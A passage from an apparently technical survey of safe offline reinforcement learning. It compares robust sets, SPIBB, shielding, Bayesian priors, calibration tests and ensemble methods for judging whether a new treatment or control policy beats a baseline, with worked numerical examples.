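| +0.1 (96%) or −10 (4%) | 0.96 | −0.304 | −7.98 | −1.76 |
| +10 (90%) or −0.1 (10%) | 0.90 | 8.99 | −0.10 | 5.86 |
| +6 (90%) or −48 (10%) | 0.90 | 0.60 | −48 | −16.1 |

If a positive result means switching, 1-of-5 gives a different decision from the 95% test on the first two candidates and from the average on the third. CVaR rejects all three because it excludes gains outside the worst 5%. It rejects the second by only 0.1, so a decision-maker who uses CVaR may want to accept a small loss in the worst cases.

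All these measures depend on finding the rare losses. If a disaster occurs in 1% of models, 250 draws have an 8% chance of missing it. If they do miss it, the average, the CVaR and the k-of-N value will all be too high.

The k-of-N measure also makes it easier to search for a policy. Chen and Bowling turn the search into a game in which N models are drawn at random, an opponent picks the k worst for the current policy, and the decision-maker adjusts the policy in response. For a fixed horizon, repeated play finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. When transition probabilities are unknown, the time can grow exponentially with the horizon, so the method suits problems with few steps, such as two- or three-stage treatments.

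Chen and Bowling prove a similar result for other measures whose weights vary smoothly enough and never increase with the percentile. A single percentile fails the second condition because it gives no weight to the models below it.

No single choice of k and N is right for every decision, so the choice reflects how much the decision-maker fears a bad model. The 1-of-100 measure puts 63% of its weight on the worst 1% of models, and as N increases further, the measure approaches the worst case.

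## The case for deciding by the worst plausible model

Under the worst-case rule, a decision-maker switches to the new policy only if it is good enough in every model in a plausible set. One reason for this caution is that the decision can depend mostly on the prior when data are scarce. Suppose the usual treatment succeeds in 60% of cases and nobody has tried the alternative. With a uniform prior on its success rate, the alternative has a 40% probability of being better. If an optimistic analyst instead chose a Beta(18, 2) prior, which has a mean of 90%, the probability would be 99.9%.

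An analyst can build the set of plausible models from counts without choosing a prior. If the hospital has no records of the alternative treatment, the set includes a model in which that treatment's success rate is zero, so the hospital keeps the usual treatment whatever the analyst believes.

### Building a plausible set from counts

The usual way to build such a set is to limit how far the true transition probabilities can lie from the observed shares. The L1 distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Moving 0.1 of probability from one next state to another creates a distance of 0.2.

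Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, include every model whose probabilities for each state-action pair lie within a distance e(s, a) of the observed shares. For S states and A actions, the radius is

e(s, a) = √[(2/N(s, a)) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ)].

The radius comes from an inequality by Weissman and colleagues. After N visits to a state-action pair, the chance that the observed shares of next states are at least ε from the true probabilities is at most (2^S − 2) exp(−Nε²/2). The factor contains 2^S because the shares could be wrong on any subset of the S next states. The radius is large enough to keep this chance at or below δ/(SA) for each of the SA pairs. These chances add up to at most δ, so the set contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ.

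The Michigan data have about 1,900 records per state-action pair on average. With 60 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, that many records give a radius of 0.23, so the worst model can move about 11 percentage points of probability from good next states to bad ones. The sepsis problem has 1,000 states and 25 actions, and a pair needs 354 visits before its radius falls below 2 and the set excludes any transition probabilities. Pairs have four visits on average, so the set excludes nothing for a typical pair.

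Knowledge of the environment can make the set of plausible models smaller. Petrik and colleagues consider a battery owner who buys and sells electricity at changing prices. The physics of charging is well understood, so only the movements between ten price levels are uncertain, rather than the transitions for all 1,000 state-action pairs. Every purchase or sale then adds to the same ten sets of counts.

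### The candidate's worst value and its worst difference

An analyst can apply the worst case in two ways. Write Ξ for the plausible set. The first way is to look for the policy with the highest worst value:

maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of V(π, M).

An MDP with such a set is known as a robust MDP. To make sure that the resulting policy improves on the baseline, the analyst can require its lowest value in the set to exceed the baseline's highest. The second way is to look for the policy with the best worst-case difference:

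maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of [V(π, M) − V(b, M)].

Petrik and colleagues call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution is at least as good as the baseline in every model in the set.

The first test can reject an obvious improvement because it evaluates the two policies in different models. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the candidate earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state. Both policies then take the same action in a second state, which is worth +10 in one model and −10 in the other. The candidate's value is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The first test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the candidate. It would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because −10 is less than 10. The second test compares the policies within each model and finds a gain of 1 in both.

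The two-step example shows the same effect with uncertain probabilities. With two outcomes per action and three unknown probabilities, Weissman's inequality gives these ranges at δ = 0.05:

| Unknown | Observed share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| p_a | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| p_b | 0.90 | 0.55 to 1 |
| q | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.97 |

The first test compares the candidate's lowest value, 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, with the baseline's highest, 0.97 × 0.75 = 0.73, which gives a possible loss of 0.39. But q must be the same for both policies within a single model, so the largest possible loss is 0.97 × (0.75 − 0.55), or about 0.19. The decision-maker keeps the baseline in either case.

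Mixing actions at random can guarantee a gain when no single action does. In another of their examples, action 1 gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and 0 in the second, and action 2 does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but a policy that takes each one half the time gains 0.5 in both models.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their solution can fall short of the optimal policy. This bound weights the radius in each state by how often the optimal policy and the baseline visit that state, so errors in states that neither policy visits don't affect the bound. Their bound for the best policy in the single estimated model depends on the largest radius in any state, and that policy may be worse than the baseline.

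### Why the worst difference is hard to compute

A policy's lowest value is easy to find when each state-action pair has its own limit. The analyst works through the states by dynamic programming and, for each pair, moves as much probability as that limit allows towards the next states with the lowest values.

This method fails for the difference between two policies. If both pass through the same state, a bad transition there lowers both values, and whether the difference rises or falls depends on how often each policy visits the state. Those frequencies depend on the transition probabilities chosen elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst difference is NP-hard even for one fixed candidate policy, although such a candidate is easy to test with sampled models.

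The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline are known exactly. The baseline's value is then the same in every model in the set, so the policy with the best worst-case value also has the best worst-case improvement over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues approximate this case by setting the radius to zero for every action that the baseline takes. They argue that the data usually come from running the baseline, so its transitions are well recorded, and that errors in them often affect both policies alike.

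Laroche and colleagues criticise this approximation because, if the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, all the radii become zero and the method relies entirely on the single estimated model. They add that the method needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

### From the worst case to a probability

If a candidate wins throughout a set that holds most of the posterior, its probability of improvement must be high. To prove this, let Ξ hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability, and let W be the set of all models in which the candidate beats the baseline by at least m. If the candidate does so in every model in Ξ, then W contains Ξ, so

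P(W | D) ≥ P(Ξ | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

P(W | D) is the probability, given the data D, that the new policy beats the baseline. Behzadian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the value of a single policy. The set of plausible models must contain 1 − δ of the posterior probability. The radius formula does not ensure this, because its 1 − δ is how often the method's set would contain the true model over repeated datasets.

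The converse is false, because a candidate that is very likely better can still lose in the worst model of a set. In the two-step example, an analyst can build a set from the posterior by taking the central 98.3% interval for each of the three probabilities, which together contain 95% of the posterior. In the set's worst model, p_b is about 0.65, p_a is about 0.71, and the candidate loses by about 0.05. The posterior probability that the candidate is better is still 0.996.

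The shape of the set causes this disagreement. The worst model combines an unusually low p_b with an unusually high p_a, and that combination is far less probable than either value alone. A set shaped for this comparison, such as W with a margin of zero, would avoid the problem. That set contains 99.6% of the posterior probability, and the candidate is at least as good as the baseline in every model in it. But defining the set this way turns the worst-case rule into a test of the probability of improvement.

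### What the worst case gives up

The earlier Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, shows how much caution a badly shaped set can add. Write p₃ for the probability of the bad state. The value of the action is

0.25(1 − p₃) − p₃ = 0.25 − 1.25p₃.

Under the posterior, p₃ exceeds any number x with probability (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 0.077, so the 20th percentile of the value is 0.153. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 0.17.

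To find a robust value with 80% confidence, the same paper builds an L1 set from 100 posterior draws, with a radius of 0.277. The worst model in the set has probabilities 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, which give a value of 0.025. The posterior probability that p₃ is below 0.18 is about 98%. A decision-maker who asked for 80% confidence would therefore get a value that holds with about 98% confidence and would give up about 0.13 of guaranteed value.

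The radius is so large because the L1 distance counts every difference in the probabilities. The draws differ mostly in how they divide probability between the first two states, which pay the same reward. This variation cannot affect the value, but the set must be large enough to cover it. In the worst model, the whole radius can then go toward making the bad state more likely.

Behzadian and colleagues address this by giving more weight to differences that affect the value. For the same posterior and confidence level, they report a guaranteed value of −0.06 with a standard set and 0.16 with a reshaped one. A set that holds 80% of the posterior can't guarantee more than the exact 20th percentile of the value, which is 0.153, so the reported 0.16 must include a little sampling or rounding error.

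*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids building a set at all. Its method resembles ordinary dynamic programming, but values each action at a low percentile over the sampled models instead of at its average. The result is still a lower bound on the percentile of the whole policy's value. The paper also shows that standard posterior sets can grow considerably with the number of states, while the sets implied by its own method do not.

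### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A simpler form of caution is to change the policy only where there are enough records. Laroche and colleagues call their version safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). Ideally, they would choose the policy with the highest value in the maximum-likelihood model among all those that lose no more than ζ to the baseline in any plausible model. This is too hard to compute, so SPIBB searches a smaller group of policies:

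1. Choose a minimum number of visits, and mark every state-action pair with fewer.
2. For each marked pair, copy the probability with which the baseline takes the action.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that the minimum is 20 visits and that a state has four actions:

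| Action | Baseline probability | Visits | Estimated value | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 15 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |

Action 3 has by far the highest estimate, but with only 15 visits, that could be luck. The best-estimate rule would take it every time, while SPIBB takes it no more often than the baseline does. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take a marked action less often than the baseline, but never more often. In this state, the variant would drop action 4 and take action 2 with probability 0.85. They could not prove a safety guarantee for the variant, but it did better than the original in most of their tests.

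Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the strict cut-off with a budget for change. In each state s, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is again an error that shrinks with the number of visits. One version of this error limits mistakes in the estimated value of an action followed by the baseline. It has no 2^S term, because it concerns a single number and not a whole set of transition probabilities.

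With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this error is 0.91 for an action with 20 visits and 0.09 for one with 2,000. If ε = 0.1, the policy can move about 10 percentage points of probability from an action with 2,000 visits to one with 20, or about 55 points between two actions with 2,000 visits each.

Nadjahi and colleagues prove that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the maximum value if the changes in each state look beneficial on average when the baseline acts afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this limit is twice the maximum value, which is the most any policy could lose, since values lie between plus and minus the maximum. Their broader guarantee drops the condition on the changes but needs an extra assumption about how errors spread from one state to the next.

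### How many visits the guarantees need

The strict guarantees need far more data than most problems can supply. Building on the result of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues give a condition under which the best policy in the maximum-likelihood model loses no more than ζ to the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ. Every state-action pair must have at least

8V²/[ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

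visits, where V is the largest absolute value that a policy can have.

The small grid used to test SPIBB has 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. If the tolerance ζ is a tenth of V and δ is 0.05, the first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is 25.6. The condition therefore requires about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair, or 820 million transitions in all.

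Almost all of this requirement comes from the squared terms. Halving the tolerance quadruples it, and so does raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.975. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds only 9%.

SPIBB removes the need for every pair to meet the condition, because it copies the baseline for pairs with too few visits. Its own bound on the loss is

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N_min) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain,

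where N_min is the minimum number of visits and the estimated gain is the new policy's lead over the baseline in the maximum-likelihood model. If the analyst counts on no estimated gain, a tolerance of a tenth of V requires N_min to be 32.8 million. This is four times the earlier figure, but it applies only to pairs where the policy may change freely.

In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues mostly set N_min between 5 and 20. At 20, the first term of the bound is about 128 times V, so the bound guarantees nothing. Support for SPIBB at these settings comes from simulations and from the fact that it is generally sensible not to act on only a handful of records.

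Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduce the requirement by removing the term 2^S. They replace each transition to one of many next states with a chain of two-way choices. The first choice is whether the next state is state 1; if not, the second is whether it is state 2, and so on. The chain gives every next state the same probability as before, but each step has only two outcomes, so a much smaller radius is enough. The chain appears only in the proof, so an analyst can run SPIBB unchanged.

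The logarithm becomes ln(8 × S² × A² / δ). The table shows the visits required for each pair that the policy may change, with the same settings as before and no estimated gain:

| States | SPIBB's original bound | With two-way choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 21.8 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million |

The original requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new one grows only with the logarithm of that number. A second version reduces the requirement further by computing the uncertainty of each two-way choice from a Beta posterior. But it assumes a uniform prior, so it loses one of the main attractions of the worst-case approach. Wienhöft and colleagues say that even with these improvements, a problem with 100 states needs more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

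### When the baseline is not safe enough

A policy can match the baseline's value and still be dangerous. SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarce, including its dangerous actions. Comparing policies by a single value can also miss an increase in risk. A new policy that enters a forbidden state in 15% of runs, compared with the baseline's 10%, can still have a higher value if it earns enough reward in the other runs.

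Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a shield, which is a rule that blocks actions with too high a risk. The analyst must specify which states are unsafe, which states are the target and which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the counts to put an interval around each transition probability, so that all the intervals together contain the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.
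2. For each state-action pair, compute the probability of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. Assume the worst probabilities within the intervals, but the safest possible actions afterwards.
3. Block every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

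One of their test problems has 50 states and 4 actions, with four possible next states for each state-action pair. With δ = 0.1, the intervals extend 0.22 on either side of the estimate after 100 visits, and 0.02 after 10,000. With fewer than five visits, they exclude almost no probabilities. The shield can then block useful actions simply because their risk is unknown. There may also be states where no action meets the limit. Galesloot and colleagues then allow the actions that come closest to it, but the guarantee no longer covers those states.

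With the shield, SPIBB also compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original one. The new policy should be approximately no worse than the shielded baseline, but that baseline may earn less than the original because the shield blocks some profitable but risky actions. A hospital would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth that loss.

Limiting the risk of each action does not fully limit the risk of a whole episode. The shield does not account for risks already taken, and it assumes the safest actions from the next step on. Suppose an action has a 15% chance of leading to an unsafe state and otherwise leaves the situation unchanged, and a safe route to the target is always available. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the action every time, even if the data make the intervals very narrow. A policy that takes it ten times in a row enters the unsafe state with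 probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. To limit the total risk, the analyst also has to compute the probability that the finished policy enters an unsafe state during an episode.

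## Whether the posterior probability can be trusted

Supporters of the three decision rules disagree mainly about whether a reported 95% probability of improvement can be trusted. That probability depends on the analyst's prior and on which states and transitions the analyst allows. In large problems, it also depends on how well the posterior is approximated.

### How much the prior decides

In the earlier example, a treatment succeeds in 60% of cases and the alternative is untried. A uniform prior gives the alternative a probability of 0.40 of being better. A Beta(2, 1) prior, with a mean success rate of two in three, gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A Beta(1, 9) prior, with a mean of one in ten, gives 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. The table shows how these probabilities change if 70% of tries then succeed.

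| Prior | No tries | 14 successes in 20 | 140 successes in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 9) | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

After 20 tries, the first two analysts nearly agree, but the third still thinks the alternative is probably worse. After 200 tries, all three would put the probability that it is better above 95%.

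Sonabend-W and colleagues argue that results depend less on the prior as data accumulate, so an analyst can use any convenient working model. That argument offers little reassurance for their own sepsis data, which contain about four records per state-action pair.

### Flat priors with many states

Song and colleagues describe a Dirichlet prior with weight 1 on every possible next state as a common choice when the analyst has no prior knowledge. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), a guide to making decisions by sampling from a posterior, calls these weights pseudo-observations. With 1,000 possible next states, the prior counts as much as 1,000 real observations. If there were only four real records, the prior would make up 99.6% of the combined count.

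Such a prior implies strong beliefs about values, even though it looks neutral. Suppose 500 of the next states are good and 500 are bad. The Dirichlet weights of grouped states add up, so the total probability of reaching a good state has a Beta(500, 500) prior. Before seeing any data, the analyst is therefore 95% sure that any given action leads to a good state between 47% and 53% of the time.

This can produce absurd comparisons in both directions. The next table compares weight 1 per state with weight 0.001 per state, which adds up to one pseudo-observation.

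| Records of reaching a good state | Probability that the alternative is better, weight 1 | Same, weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 600 of 1,000, alternative 90 of 100 | 0.23 | above 0.999 |
| Baseline 300 of 1,000, alternative never tried | above 0.999 | 0.63 |

In the first row, the strong prior pulls the alternative's rate from 90% down to 54%, while the baseline, with ten times the data, stays at 55%. In the second row, the analyst becomes almost certain that an untried action is an improvement.

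Published studies use different prior weights, and some make them hard to find. In the main text, Sonabend-W and colleagues specify a Dirichlet prior for transitions and a normal-gamma prior for rewards, but do not give the weights. They acknowledge that the priors were wrong for some state-action pairs in Riverswim. Riverswim has only six states, so a weight of 1 would add just six pseudo-observations per pair, whereas in the sepsis problem the same weight would overwhelm the records.

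*OPSRL-SSP* (2026), which concerns learning by direct practice, allows the prior to put zero weight on some next states. Every sampled model then gives those states zero probability until someone observes a transition to them. This keeps the prior's total weight small, but for a hospital it would rule out any rare complication missing from the records.

An analyst can at least repeat the calculation under several priors. For clinical trials, Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, give regulators and the trial's sponsor separate priors. The regulators' prior is used to judge whether the new treatment has proved effective, and the sponsor's to decide whether to abandon the trial as futile. In a hospital, the committee could choose the prior, rather than the people who developed the new policy. If a reasonable sceptic's prior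 reverses the decision, the data are not sufficient to settle it.

### Two meanings of "with probability 95%"

The posterior probability treats the dataset as fixed and the environment as uncertain. Many safety guarantees instead fix the environment and treat the dataset as random. Wienhöft and colleagues and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) both define safe policy improvement this way, for one fixed but unknown MDP. If the baseline produced many datasets in that MDP and a method turned each one into a new policy, δ = 0.05 would mean that at most 5% of those policies could fall short of the baseline by more than the tolerance.

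A method can meet one of these guarantees without meeting the other. Suppose the new treatment has a true success rate of 55% and the baseline has one of 60%. An analyst observes ten tries and switches to the new treatment if the posterior probability that it is better reaches 95%.

| Prior | Successes needed in ten tries | Share of datasets that lead to a wrong switch |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 9 | 2% |
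| Beta(18, 2) | 5 | 74% |

The analyst with the Beta(18, 2) prior calculated correctly. If the success rates of new treatments followed that distribution, a rate as low as 55% would be very rare, and at least 95% of the switches would be right, although this would not help a hospital whose treatment is one of the rare ones with a low rate.

The two meanings agree when the estimated gain is normally distributed around the true gain with a known standard error and the prior is flat. In that case, an estimate 1.645 standard errors above zero gives a 95% posterior probability that the true gain is positive. If the true gain were zero, an estimate at least that high would occur in 5% of datasets. Many models with a fixed number of parameters come close to this case when data are plentiful.

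Fellows and colleagues prove a related result for Bayesian offline learning. Under standard conditions, the average loss over datasets from one true environment shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. They warn that a user cannot tell from such a rate whether a particular dataset is large enough.

The posterior probability, in either meaning, does not measure how strongly the data favor a difference over no difference. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a high probability of a positive effect cannot settle that question. Settling it requires comparing a model with an effect to one without. The distinction matters less for a choice between two policies, because switching between equally good policies wastes only the effort of the change, which the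 margin can account for.

### Testing calibration by simulation

Stated probabilities are calibrated if events given a 95% probability happen 95% of the time. An analyst can test this before using the real data:

1. Draw an environment from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the real size by running the baseline in it.
3. Build the candidate from that dataset, by the same method as in the real analysis.
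4. Compute the candidate's posterior probability of improvement.
5. Check in the drawn environment whether the candidate really beats the baseline by the margin.
6. Repeat many times, group the runs by their stated probabilities, and compare each group with its actual share of wins.

If about 500 runs state a probability near 0.95, the share of wins among them has a standard error of about 0.01.

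In the single-treatment example, a correctly calculated posterior probability should match how often the true success rate is above 60%. If 11,000 treatments have success rates drawn from the uniform prior and each is tried ten times, each count from 0 to 10 successes occurs about 1,000 times. About 970 of the treatments with nine successes have a true rate above 60%, which matches the posterior probability of 0.97 for nine successes.

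Schad and colleagues use a related check, simulation-based calibration, to test software that compares hypotheses. The posterior probability of a hypothesis, averaged over many simulated datasets, must equal its prior probability, which is 0.40 in the example. A different average indicates a programming error or a poor approximation.

These tests draw environments from the analyst's own prior, so they cannot show whether the prior describes the real world. Suppose the success rates of real treatments cluster around 50%, following a Beta(10, 10) distribution, while the analyst uses the uniform prior. The software still passes the test and reports a probability of 0.97 after nine successes, but only about 66% of real treatments with that record succeed more than 60% of the time. The tests will also not detect a feature of the real environment that no model in the prior contains, such as a hidden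 cause of illness.

A harder test is to simulate environments from a distribution other than the model's prior. For example, the analyst can simulate patients with an extra hidden variable and analyse the records without it. If policies given a 95% probability of beating the baseline do so only 70% of the time, the method is overconfident when that variable is missing. The test can't show whether real patients have such a variable.

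### The argument over error rates in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have argued for years about which kind of error to control. Regulators commonly require a Bayesian trial to limit its type I error rate, the chance of declaring an ineffective treatment effective. Arjas and Gasbarra oppose this requirement. Their own rule tests the probability that the improvement exceeds a minimum important difference.

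The practical dispute is about looking at the results before the trial ends. With a flat prior, a 95% threshold and a treatment no better than the control, a single look gives a false success in 5% of trials. Two equally spaced looks raise this to about 8%, and five raise it to about 13%. To bring the rate back to 5%, designers must raise the threshold, which makes a real benefit harder to detect.

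Arjas and Gasbarra reply that extra looks at the data leave the posterior probability unchanged, provided that their timing depends only on results already seen. They would replace the type I error rate with the false discovery probability, the chance that a declared success is false. The trial declares success only when the posterior probability of error is below 5%, so the average of those probabilities is also below 5%, however many looks there are.

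Controlling the error rate does not ensure that most declared successes are true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new treatments work, and a test passes 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Then 80 effective treatments and 45 useless ones pass, so 36% of approvals are wrong. The false discovery probability measures this risk directly, but it is correct only if the prior matches the mix of treatments that reach a trial. A regulator therefore has reason to ask for a figure that doesn't depend on a sponsor's prior, which may be optimistic.

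After calculating the posterior probability, an analyst comparing policies can also simulate datasets from environments in which the candidate gains nothing and count how often it would pass. If a 95% threshold lets such a candidate pass in 74% of datasets, as in the example above, the committee can see how heavily the decision relies on the prior.

### A candidate chosen on the same data

Most offline methods use the same records to find a good policy and to evaluate it. Many statisticians distrust this because the evaluation is not independent of the search. Bayesians reply, as with the earlier short list of candidates, that the posterior already accounts for the data, so the search does not invalidate it.

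This answer is correct if the prior is. Step 3 of the calibration test includes the search, and the stated probabilities still match how often the new policy beats the baseline. But a search makes a bad prior more dangerous because it selects the actions whose records make them look best.

Suppose a hospital tries 100 treatments ten times each, and every treatment has a true success rate of 50%. There is a 66% chance that at least one treatment succeeds nine or ten times. If that happens, an analyst who uses a separate uniform prior for each treatment will assign a probability of at least 0.97 to the best one having a true success rate above 60%. If the true rates were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the prior assumes, the same claim would be right at least 97% of the time, even though the analyst picked the best of 100 treatments.

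A hierarchical prior, which uses the records of all 100 treatments to estimate how much they differ, would largely prevent this mistake. The success counts would vary about as much as chance alone predicts, so the prior would pull the best treatment's estimate back towards 50%. Another defence is to test the policy on separate data, such as the Michigan researchers' 2019 records. Holding data back leaves less for building the policy, but the test doesn't rely on the prior to correct for the search.

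The Bayesian answer does not cover an analyst who tries several priors or state definitions and reports the one under which the candidate policy passes.

### Errors that every sampled model shares

Sampled models differ in their transition probabilities, but they all use the states and assumptions the analyst chose. If these are wrong, drawing more models or collecting more records of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

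Hidden confounding is a common example in medicine. Sonabend-W and colleagues note that doctors mostly give drugs to sick patients, so a naive method can conclude that the drugs are harmful. Suppose a state merges 1,000 severely ill and 1,000 mildly ill patients, and the records don't distinguish them:

| Patients | Given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
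| Severe | 900 of 1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Mild | 100 of 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Merged state | 1,000 of 2,000 | 72.5% | 87% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the merged state it appears to lower survival by 14.5 percentage points. That difference is about eight standard errors, so survival would be higher without the drug in nearly every sampled model. With ten times as many patients, the analyst would be even more certain of the wrong answer. Recording severity would solve the problem here, provided that doctors' decisions did not also depend on something else missing from the records.

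Merging states can mislead an analyst even without confounding. Suppose half of a fleet is of each of the two earlier types of machine, which earn 1 a day and survive each day with probability 0.80 or 0.96. If the analyst merges both types into one state called "running", the daily survival rate in the records is 14/15, because the longer-lasting machines contribute more days. This model correctly predicts average earnings of 15 when every machine runs until it fails. For a new policy that retires machines after five days, it predicts 4.38, but the true average is 3.99.

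Matching the baseline's results, as the Michigan model did, is therefore not enough to validate a model for a different policy.

Using more states reduces merging but leaves fewer records for each pair. If the prior gives every next state a weight of 1, adding states also makes the prior heavier. Neither the sepsis study, with 1,000 states, nor the Michigan study, with 60, avoids both problems.

The environment may also change after the records end. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a change from gaps in the data. Gaps leave the analyst uncertain about the environment that produced the records, whereas a new drug or a different mix of patients changes the environment itself. The paper cites earlier studies in which policies learned offline became brittle under such changes.

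An analyst can give older records less weight. If each year counts half as much as the next, five years with equal numbers of records count as about 1.9 years of current data, so the posterior becomes wider. This helps with gradual change but does not predict a sudden one. Ni and colleagues prefer policies that keep learning from what happens after deployment. To evaluate such a policy, the analyst would have to simulate its learning in every sampled model.

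### Neural networks in place of the posterior

Exact posterior sampling is usually impossible in problems with continuous states, such as controlling a robot. Researchers instead train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward, and treat each network as one draw from the posterior. Ni and colleagues describe disagreement among the networks as a proxy for uncertainty and list more reliable measures as an open problem.

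Fellows and colleagues train their ensemble with randomised priors, meaning that each network adds a fixed random function to a trainable one. Training makes the networks' predictions agree where there are data, while the fixed random functions tend to keep them different elsewhere.

To check the ensemble, Fellows and colleagues compare the squared error of its average prediction with the spread of its members' predictions around that average. If the true environment were like another draw from the posterior, the two would be equal on average. An error much larger than the spread means that the networks' predictions are closer together than their accuracy justifies. Fellows and colleagues choose the ensemble's settings so that the two are roughly equal and their sum is small.

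They call this sum the posterior information loss and prove that it limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is strict only when the loss is tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss must be below about 0.000025 to guarantee a shortfall of less than a tenth of the maximum. The sum is therefore more useful for choosing settings than as a guarantee. The error is also computed from the recorded data, so only the spread can reveal problems with actions outside that data.

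The tests used five simulated environments with three random seeds each, and datasets that covered a wide range of behaviour. Once the ensemble was calibrated, the policies' true performance consistently fell within the predicted range. The average error of the predicted values was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation, an established way to estimate a policy's value from records. The results are encouraging for value estimates, but there are too few of them to confirm a stated 95%. Even if performance fell inside the range for all fifteen combinations of environment and seed, a true coverage of 82% would still be plausible. Hospital records also rarely cover alternatives as broadly as these datasets did.

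The size of an ensemble also limits how precisely it can estimate the probability. With ten networks, the share of wins can be 90% or 100% but nothing in between. If the true probability is 0.90, ten independent draws all favour the candidate 35% of the time. Enlarging the ensemble means training more networks, whereas drawing more models from a Dirichlet posterior takes very little computation.

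Some recent methods use "posterior" in a different sense. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, intentionally give more weight to models that predict low values. They select the k lowest predictions and weight each model in proportion to exp(−q/λ), where q is its predicted value and λ controls how cautious the weighting is. If three models fit the records equally well and predict values of 10, 8 and 5, the third gets 77% of the weight when λ = 2. These weights are useful for cautious planning, but the weighted share of models in which the new policy beats the baseline is not the probability of improvement given the data.

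They also say their method gives a strict lower bound on the true return if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. A finite set of trained networks is unlikely to meet that condition exactly. Even if it does, the estimate can still exceed the true return under their inequality by λγ ln k/(1 − γ), which is zero only when k = 1.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a less pessimistic approach and weights each model by how well it agrees with the current critic, the network that estimates the values of actions. A model that predicts the recorded transitions well can lose weight because it disagrees with a mistaken critic. Both papers report strong results on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks score the returns of the learned policies, which can be good even when the ensemble's probabilities are badly calibrated.

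### BayesDICE

BayesDICE, a model-free method from Yang and colleagues (2020), reweights the recorded rewards to match those the new policy would produce. Suppose a one-step problem has 100 records, 80 of action a and 20 of action b, and the new policy always takes b. Each record of b gets a weight of 5 and each record of a gets 0, so the weighted average reward over all 100 records is the average reward of b.

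In a sequential problem, the weight is the share of time the new policy would spend on a state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the data. Under the correct weights, the visits that flow into each state match the visits to it. BayesDICE learns a distribution over the weights by penalising both violations of this balance condition and departures from a prior. Each draw of the weights gives one draw of the policy's value.

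Yang and colleagues could not compute a likelihood directly, so they use the penalty in its place. The width of the resulting distribution depends partly on how strong they make the penalty, so the distribution's calibration needs testing.

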